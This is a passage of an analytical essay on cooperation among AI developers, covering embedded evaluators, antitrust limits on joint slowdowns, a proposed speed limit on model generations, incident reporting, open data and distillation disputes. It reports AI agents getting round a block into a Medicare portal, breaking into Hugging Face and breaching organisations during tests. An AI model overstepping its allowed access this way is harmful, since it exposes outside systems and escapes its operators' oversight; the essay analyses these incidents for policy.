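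This fear limits how well evaluators can police a slowdown. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as commercially sensitive, and a rival would want those details to judge how fast Anthropic was moving. An evaluator could partly avoid this problem by confirming that a company had kept its promise without revealing how it trains its models. METR has already published some information about Anthropic's pace, reporting in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

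Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security executive Jacob Krell contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners, backed by decades of practice, that oversee large banks. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. This objection is stronger for a full audit than for pacing. A few people should be able to check whether a large training run began in November or January, but checking what every copy of a new model worked on for 14 days could take many more.

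It is harder to establish that the evaluators are independent. Anthropic says they must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic still chooses them. METR separates its embedded team from its other staff to protect Anthropic's secrets. METR will also be an attractive target for thieves. It disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its public systems earlier in the year, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

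The most serious gap is that METR's presence at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI about Anthropic but doesn't let Anthropic check whether OpenAI or Google has slowed down. OpenAI had promised a similar scheme by mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. In September, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, which provides for outside auditors but does not require them to work inside the company with an employee's access.

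### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by showing that they did some good. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

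A pacing agreement looks much like a cartel from the outside, because competitors jointly hold back a product and each would gain by secretly producing more. Slowing down could even benefit the companies financially, because each new generation of models costs more to build, as the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti pointed out. A court therefore can't assume that companies agree to slow down for safety's sake.

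A good safety argument may not be enough either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason does not allow companies to argue that competition itself is harmful.

The uncertainty also affects other forms of cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources, even when they are demonstrably beneficial. A later essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the problem. It quotes a leading developer as saying it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers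 near the frontier verifiably did so too.

A company can still slow down on its own, and US law does not generally treat similar behaviour by competitors as a conspiracy without evidence of an agreement. Companies could therefore, in principle, influence each other's pace by watching and responding, as Fudenberg and Koh describe. But a company's threat or promise can influence its rivals only if they know what it will do. The more precisely a company announces that it will slow down if its rivals do, the more the announcement looks like an offer that they can accept.

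OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. In his first essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports that this support could include waivers allowing American companies to set safety standards together. An earlier essay in Lawfare suggests that Congress could create safe harbours, which protect companies that meet set conditions. It also suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

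That guidance would help joint research more than a pause, since a court could still find that a joint limit on development harms competition. The guidance would also not bind private plaintiffs. A waiver passed by Congress would be safer, but any company could still refuse to join the agreement. A law that limits the speed of development equally for every company avoids both problems, because companies can obey it without having to agree on anything.

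### The proposed speed limit

Amodei's proposal for a law contains five principles:

1. Companies assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test models and can block dangerous ones.
3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period keeps new models from immediately speeding up work on their successors.
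5. Companies may not pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in their safeguards.

The fourth principle is the speed limit, a wait between model generations. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If the first generation took 128 days and each model helped to build the next in half the time, ten generations would take about 256 days. A 14-day wait between generations would extend this to 382 days, and a 60-day wait to 796.

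The wait has little effect until development speeds up. A 14-day wait adds 11% to a generation that takes 128 days, but nearly triples the length of one that takes 8 days. Companies would therefore give up fairly little today for protection against a sudden acceleration. The example probably overstates the delay, because companies could keep using older models during the wait.

The rule would also be hard to enforce. Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its own 14-day wait, and the law Amodei proposes would make limited exceptions for it. But a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more capable, so someone has to decide whether it counts as safety work. Anthropic decides this for itself, while under the proposed law an agency could at least set the boundary for everyone and extend the wait if necessary.

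The fifth principle resembles the pacing plan in Fudenberg and Koh's model, under which capability advances only as fast as safety. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on raising capabilities, but he prefers thresholds tied to safeguards. He leaves the regulator to set those thresholds and decide which companies the law covers.

### Who would gain from the rules

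Critics have long suspected Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company of it in 2025. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that when companies with large legal teams are regulated, they end up writing the rules and keeping others out. He also thinks that Amodei, who worries a great deal about aligning AI, does not worry at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

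A rule that applies only to the most capable models would at first burden the leaders and spare the companies behind them. But a newcomer approaching the frontier would face the same rules with less money to comply. Who bears the burden therefore depends largely on the threshold, which Amodei leaves open. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation of regulatory capture for another reason. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, and that businesses lose influence when the public pays close attention to an issue.

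Two of Amodei's requests are also the opposite of what a company seeking protection would probably ask for. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the rules. However, critics have some evidence for their view. After the draft of a bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October, one of its main lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state law.

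### The race with China

An American limit on the pace of AI development would not bind Chinese developers. President Trump has argued for lighter rules, citing the risk that China could catch up, and has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He was also sceptical of the September calls for a slowdown. His administration has instead backed the voluntary accord, which does not limit the pace of development.

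Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company lost six weeks, that would use up roughly 12% to 23% of the lead, and losing 90 days would use up 25% to 49%. The true loss should be smaller than the wait, but a law would impose the wait again with each generation of models, which could still use up a short lead.

He wants the United States to extend its lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, ending remote access from China to data centres, and protecting model weights and algorithms from theft. American companies could then slow down without falling behind. Their restraint would depend on how well export controls work, and China has a strong incentive to evade them.

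The controls may also make his third step harder, because he wants China's cooperation on safety while denying it the means to catch up. A government that sees safety talks as a way to keep it behind has less reason to join them. But a country with little chance of winning a race may be more willing to agree to end it.

After a summit in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The incident channel could help each government learn of a dangerous accident in the other country. But neither government could use it to find out how fast the other's companies were training new models, so the channel would not be enough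 by itself to verify a slowdown.

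## Shared safety research and incident reports

AI developers can also cooperate by sharing safety knowledge, which doesn't require anyone to slow down. A published safety method is close to a pure public good, and its publisher gives up little beyond the cost of the research and perhaps a small lead over rivals. An incident report can be just as useful to other developers, but it may bring its author blame, lawsuits and lost customers. Incident reports also become more useful as more developers contribute them, whereas a single good method can serve the whole industry.

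### Why firms that share information spend less

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each decide how much to spend on preventing break-ins to their computers. When a firm shares part of what it learns, that part of its spending also protects its partner. Each firm tries to minimise its spending plus its expected loss from a break-in. In one of their examples, firm *i*'s chance of a break-in is

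$$P_i = \frac{1}{(x_i+1)(\theta_j x_j+1)}$$

where $x_i$ is its own spending, $x_j$ is its partner's spending and $\theta_j$ is the fraction of its security information that the partner shares. If a break-in costs either firm 100, the formula gives these results:

| | Firm's own spending | Its chance of a break-in | Its total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm shares | 9 | 10% | 19 |
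| Both share three quarters | 4 | 5% | 9 |
| It shares nothing, its partner shares three quarters | 2.6 | 3.6% | 6.2 |

When both firms share, each cuts its own spending by more than half and is still safer than before. So lower spending doesn't mean that sharing has failed, since part of the saving is work the firms no longer duplicate. But in another of the paper's examples, a firm that receives shared information becomes slightly less secure. It cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the increase in its expected losses.

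Firms free-ride in this model in two ways. Each firm ignores the protection that its spending gives its partner, so both spend 4 when they would be better off if both spent about 5.3. Each is also tempted to withhold its information, because a partner that receives nothing goes back to spending 9, and the firm that withholds benefits from three quarters of that. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms will share nothing unless someone gives them an additional incentive.

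They reach this conclusion even though sharing is free in their model and neither firm profits from the other's break-ins. An AI developer that reports an accident may lose customers to a rival, so it has more reason to keep quiet than the firms in the model do.

Their remedy is to charge each firm for its partner's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if both behaved well. A firm that behaves well breaks even on average, while one that withholds information pays for the resulting damage. The scheme needs someone who can verify the losses. American nuclear plant operators may have had a rough version of it, if Devanney is right that liability law in effect made them insure each other.

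### Does safety pay for itself?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) applies the free-rider argument to countries as well as companies. A low risk of disaster from AI counts as a global public good because nobody can stop a particular country from benefiting from it.

The means of reducing that risk fit the definition of a public good less well. Computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and a company can keep its testing tools to itself. Some safety methods also make models more capable, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep them private. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that shared responsibility must not weaken the accountability of the few developers and states with the most power over the outcome. The public good label is most useful for explaining why voluntary spending will fall short, but it doesn't settle who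 should make up the difference.

The opposing view is that developers will pay for safety out of self-interest because it helps sell their products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) supports part of this view. In the paper's model, one company provides a base AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider isn't liable, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer model, so it has a reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it for accidents.

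Both the provider and the agencies can pay for safety training. The provider's work helps every agency at once, but it has to negotiate its fees and receives only a fraction *φ* of the gain. How well its training data carries over to the agencies' tasks depends on *ρ*, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the agencies pay a subscription and still do some training of their own. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider's investment, as a fraction of the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit, is roughly

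$$\varphi^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

If *φ* and *ρ* are both 0.5, the provider invests about a quarter of that level. The agencies make up the shortfall, so the chatbots end up equally safe, but each agency pays separately for work that the provider could have done once. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay the provider to do more, but their separate fee negotiations don't lead to this.

Competition, by contrast, pushes the agencies to invest more in safety. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Because its gain comes partly at their expense, the agencies together invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. For five agencies selling moderately similar services (*γ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1 in Tsoy's notation), the formulas put the agencies' preferred level of safety training about 50% above the level that would maximise industry profit. This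 isn't necessarily too much for the public, because industry profit excludes the harm accidents do to customers.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, which limits how far it supports the claim that customers will pay for safety. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives sound advice, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that can't help a stranger make a pathogen. Developers can recover the cost of safety from buyers to the extent that the buyers would otherwise suffer the harm. Askell and colleagues noted that much of the harm may fall on other people. The public-good argument is therefore stronger for the largest risks.

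### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the leading developers' main organisation for sharing safety information. It had six members in May 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), these companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, such as prompts that get round their safeguards (jailbreaks); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

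Because the shared information is excludable, economists would call it a club good. Excludability could help sustain sharing because a club can shut out members who only take. However, the Forum's description of the agreement mentions no minimum contribution. The three categories don't explicitly include a developer's own accidents, although some accidents would reveal a flaw or a dangerous capability.

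The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. It doesn't give the number of items or name the companies that supplied them, so outsiders can't tell whether all six members contribute or one supplies most of the items. Keeping the contents secret is reasonable, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Forum could still publish how many items each member had shared.

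The Frontier Model Forum's grants are easier to check. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 organisations, chosen from over 100 proposals, that received more than $5 million between them. Their projects include monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users and a study of how sanctions work among language-model agents. The fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It has made two rounds of grants, and the Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects.

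The Forum's fund is small. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded £27 million (about $36 million) in its first round (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). OpenAI promised the project $7.5 million, about three quarters of the $10 million figure for the Forum's fund. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also contributed to the project.

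The funding is uneven. Amazon and Meta belong to the Forum but aren't among the AI Safety Fund's named supporters, possibly because they weren't founding members. Published research may be a larger contribution than grants, but it is harder to compare. Counting papers gives a report of a minor flaw the same weight as a method that every developer adopts, and companies disagree about which papers are about safety. A company can also publish many papers while keeping its most useful tests private.

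Developers can also share their tests by running them on each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings. A rival's tests can catch problems that a developer's own tests miss, and a rival has less reason to overlook them. A rival might also exaggerate the problems, but it knows that the company it is testing is writing a similar report about the rival's models. Because the models were already public, the exercise couldn't delay an unsafe release. It also depended on both companies agreeing, unlike Anthropic's later commitment to embedded evaluators.

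### Eighty-four days to report a breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around a block on some information and into files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

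Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports and official statements, gives most of the dates for what followed.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier activity | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
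| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cybersecurity agency | 89 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 24 September | The Australian government announces the breach | 98 |

OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done for about eight of the 12 weeks before the email, a period that better monitoring of its agents could have shortened. It then knew for nearly four weeks without telling the government, and a legal deadline could have reduced that delay. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A first notice doesn't have to wait for a full explanation, because it needs to include little more than which system the agent reached and when.

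Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach.

The breach did little damage, but it could have served as a warning. It happened about three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If OpenAI had noticed it at once and told other developers, they would all have had some time to check how their agents behaved when a website refused them access. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the July attack.

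Incidents are disclosed sooner when the victim notices them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack of 11–13 July on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The oldest of those breaches may have gone unreported for three months or more. These delays may understate the problem, because nobody can measure the delay for an incident that is still secret.

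Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face attack, AI developers quickly identified similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review prompted by the same attack. One public incident thus led several companies to look for their own problems, a benefit to everyone that a developer has little reason to consider when deciding whether to report.

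### Who should have to report

Existing laws don't require much of this sharing. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to state officials, even the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with each other. GovAI wants mandatory reports to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

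The Frontier Model Forum prefers a narrower duty. It argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, and that sharing information with other companies shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report it. The Forum represents companies that would have to comply, but its concern is reasonable, since people share less when their words may become evidence against them. But Gordon and colleagues' model predicts that voluntary sharing will fail even without this fear. The Australian government also wouldn't necessarily have learned from a private channel between six developers that someone had accessed its files.

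A safe harbour could address much of the Forum's concern without leaving reporting voluntary. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $10 million in lost sales and legal claims. If the company hides the incident, there is a 20% chance that it becomes public, and the company then loses the same $10 million and pays a fine. Reporting saves the company money on average only if the fine is above $40 million. If a safe harbour halves the cost of a prompt report, a fine above $15 million is enough. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small in either case.

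In August 2026, an alliance of over 120 technology organisations, led by Nvidia, published plans for SAFE, a confidential exchange of incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that the draft also provides for notifying affected organisations promptly and for independent governance that no single vendor controls. Jacob Krell, the security executive who doubted that six evaluators were enough for Anthropic, expects near misses to be the most valuable part. An agent that tests a boundary and fails leaves no victim to report it, so other companies learn of the attempt only if its developer or operator tells them.

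Wider membership would help because frontier developers don't control every dangerous agent. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that openly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. But free-riders are harder to notice in a larger voluntary group, as Olson warned.

Representatives of 21 countries, later joined by nine more, signed a statement on controlling frontier AI that calls for countries to share reports of serious incidents. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested starting with a pilot programme that includes near misses, as international aviation does. The leaders of the United States and China had not signed the statement, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. A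 pilot limited to the signatories would therefore leave out the governments with the most direct authority over the leading developers.

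## Open data, open software and copied model outputs

AI developers also depend on things that people outside the industry made and gave away. They train their models on encyclopedias, forums and public code, and do much of their computing with free software. American developers now complain that Chinese rivals are taking from them in turn by training on the outputs of American models.

Copying a Wikipedia article leaves it intact for everyone else. But a crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, uses server capacity that the site pays for, which leaves less for other users. Training on a rival's model outputs also leaves the rival's model intact, but it copies something the owner meant to sell.

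### What crawlers cost Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* reports that bandwidth use on its sites has risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. In a post reprinted by The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Foundation attributed the increase mostly to programs that collect openly licensed images for AI models.

Bots account for about 35% of pageviews but at least 65% of the most costly traffic, according to Foundation figures quoted in *Robots all the way down*, by the blogger jsr6720. On those numbers, a bot's pageview creates at least 3.4 times as much costly traffic as a person's. People mostly read popular pages, which the Foundation copies to caching centres around the world. Crawlers request everything, including pages that hardly anyone opens, and the main data centres have to supply those pages.

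Much of this load is avoidable. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out that Wikipedia already offers its content as bulk downloads. But a company that crawls the site instead saves itself some trouble, while the Foundation pays for the extra traffic.

Meanwhile, fewer people seem to be visiting Wikipedia. In May 2025 the Foundation noticed a surge of apparently human traffic, mostly from Brazil, that turned out to be bots. After improving its detection, it found that human pageviews were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation, quoted in FlowingData (2025), blamed AI and social media, especially search engines that answer questions directly. Google disputes that its AI summaries reduce traffic to publishers, according to Storyboard18's *Wikipedia reports 8% fall in human traffic* (2025).

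The 8% fall is also uncertain, because the chart in Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* uses the improved counts only from April 2025. If disguised bots had already inflated the 2024 figures, the real fall was smaller.

### Questions that nobody asks in public

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, provides better evidence. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared it with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was a poorer substitute. The comparison implied that ChatGPT had reduced posting by 15.6%, and the effect was still growing when the study ended. Later work estimated a 25% fall within six months. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 22% fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, but it had no comparison sites.

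Basic questions declined faster than harder ones after ChatGPT's release. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used an AI model to classify 54,600 questions posted over five years. Basic questions made up about 33% of the total before the release and 6.7% three years later. If only basic questions had declined, the total would have fallen by about 29%, so any larger fall means that people also posted fewer harder questions.

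Losing basic questions needn't hurt the site much, because many of them repeat earlier ones. Votes on posts held steady in the first months, which suggests that their quality did too. The loss of newer users is a greater concern. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research showing that these users account for most of the decline, while experienced contributors stay. The site will eventually need to replace those contributors, who were once new users themselves.

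This decline hasn't happened everywhere. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities where people ask questions that a model can answer directly with control communities. Its estimate rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. Reddit users may want other people's experience or company as well as an answer, which would make a chatbot a weaker substitute. The study covers the period around ChatGPT's launch, so it can't rule out a later decline.

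A site that loses visitors may also lose contributors, and with them the new material that attracted readers and AI developers. There is reasonably good evidence that visits have fallen, at least for Stack Overflow. For Wikipedia, the loss of contributors is mostly inferred. If readership fell by 8% every year and the number of editors fell at the same rate, the site would lose about a third of its editors in five years. The loss of useful material is harder to establish because the questions still posted on Stack Overflow are longer and more detailed than before, so AI developers may be getting less data but of better quality.

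When someone asks a chatbot instead of a forum, the answer also stays in a private conversation. The chatbot's developer may be able to learn from it, depending on the user's settings, but other programmers and rival developers can't find it. This turns a public good into a private one, even if the person who asked got a better answer.

### How fast the open web is closing

Website owners have responded by restricting crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited the terms of service and robots.txt files of 14,000 web domains that feed widely used training datasets. A robots.txt file asks crawlers to keep away from some or all of a site. In one year, new robots.txt restrictions covered about 5% of the text in C4, one of those datasets, and over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

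A robots.txt file is only a request, so a developer that respects it gets less data than a rival that doesn't. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also started testing a scheme that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. The blocks work without the developer's cooperation, but only if Cloudflare can recognise the crawler, which is difficult when crawlers disguise themselves, as the bots that posed as Brazilian readers did.

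### Free software and the people who maintain it

Free software rarely fails for lack of people willing to write it. Somebody writes a small tool for their own needs and publishes it. Other programmers build on it because it works and is free, and others build on their programs, often without knowing that they depend on the original tool. One good version is enough for everyone, so hardly anyone writes a second. In the terms of the earlier games, the tool is a best-shot good, the kind for which Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted the most free-riding. Copying the tool takes no work from its author, but every new user can send bug reports and requests, and every important user makes the tool more attractive to attack.

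The attack on xz in 2024 exploited this weakness. xz is a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone, as an unpaid hobby. In 2022 he wrote that long-term mental health problems limited how much he could do. Someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful contributions since 2021, while other accounts, probably fake, complained about the slow progress and pressed Collin to share control, which he did. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor that could let its maker run commands on other people's servers.

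Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later because logins on his machine were taking half a second too long. The affected versions had not yet reached most servers. Thousands of companies depended on xz, and any of them could have paid for a second maintainer or a review of the code, but none had enough at stake to do it for the rest.

At curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, the scarce resource is the maintainers' attention. In January 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's rewards for reporting security flaws after a flood of poor reports, many written by AI. He had said in 2025 that only about one report in 20 described a real vulnerability. If three people each spend an hour on every report, they spend 60 hours for each real flaw, while the sender of a report spends a few minutes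 and might win a reward. AI can also help. In 2025 a researcher using AI tools sent curl a long list of possible bugs, and Stenberg's team fixed dozens of them.

Companies pay for open software, but unevenly. A 2024 survey by Linux Foundation, GitHub and Harvard researchers estimated that organisations contribute about $7.7 billion a year, 86% of it as employees' working time. Those employees work on what their employer needs. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, 60% of maintainers said they were unpaid. The same year, the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that widely used open software would cost about $4 billion to rewrite once, but $8.8 trillion if every company that uses it had to write its own. The second figure is more an upper limit than a measure of value, since companies would share the work or do without the software. Still,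 the gap between the two figures explains why many users can depend on software that few of them would pay to maintain.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The "teacher" answers a large number of questions, and the "student" learns to produce similar answers. Developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or when an open model's licence permits it.

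The dispute is about copying a competitor's model outputs without permission. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Just Security reports that OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions.

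Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named more companies and gave much larger totals.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
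|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million | Not given |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | 3.4 million | Not given |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 | Not given |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days, June–July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
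| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |

All these totals are minimums, and the daily averages assume that "May–July" means three full months. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own. It says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

Anthropic says that it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and technical infrastructure, and sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. Its most telling evidence is that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. Customers also switch to new models, so the timing isn't proof by itself, but Anthropic says that the timing also matched MiniMax's public product plans. Outsiders can't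 examine the underlying records.

The US government has backed the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much Chinese AI depends on distillation. The number of exchanges shows how much a company collected but not how much its models improved.

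Parts of the advisory are also careless. It says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, so it can't have contributed to the original version. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used. OpenAI released that model under a licence that lets anyone build on it, so distilling it would be authorised under the Frontier Model Forum's definition.

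OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI found more than 15,000 users trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning in July. It linked a core group to Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the users were connected. The activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, so if Moonshot used the collected data at all, most of it probably went into later models.

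### The replies, and the charge of hypocrisy

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot had not publicly answered OpenAI when The Register covered the accusation, according to Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema*, and Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the claim about fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime itself of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

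A more awkward reply is that the accusers also trained on other people's work. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries. That was around $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Music publishers are suing Anthropic for over $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). OpenAI also faces copyright suits. Both companies argue that US law allows training on copyrighted material as fair use.

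The two kinds of taking differ in that a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names has agreed to terms it intends to break, while most website owners never made an agreement with the crawler. But writers whose books were pirated didn't consent either, and they had no way to ban the downloader's account. The economic complaint is the same in both cases, that someone paid to make something and someone else used it to build a competing product. A developer that calls this free-riding when others copy its model's outputs has a weak case for calling it progress when Stack Overflow's content is taken.

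Distillation could discourage investment in new models. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $150 million a month until a rival sells a close copy, and nothing after that. The developer breaks even only if the copy takes almost seven months to arrive. If it arrives after four months, the developer loses $400 million. Real developers keep some customers, so the loss would be smaller.

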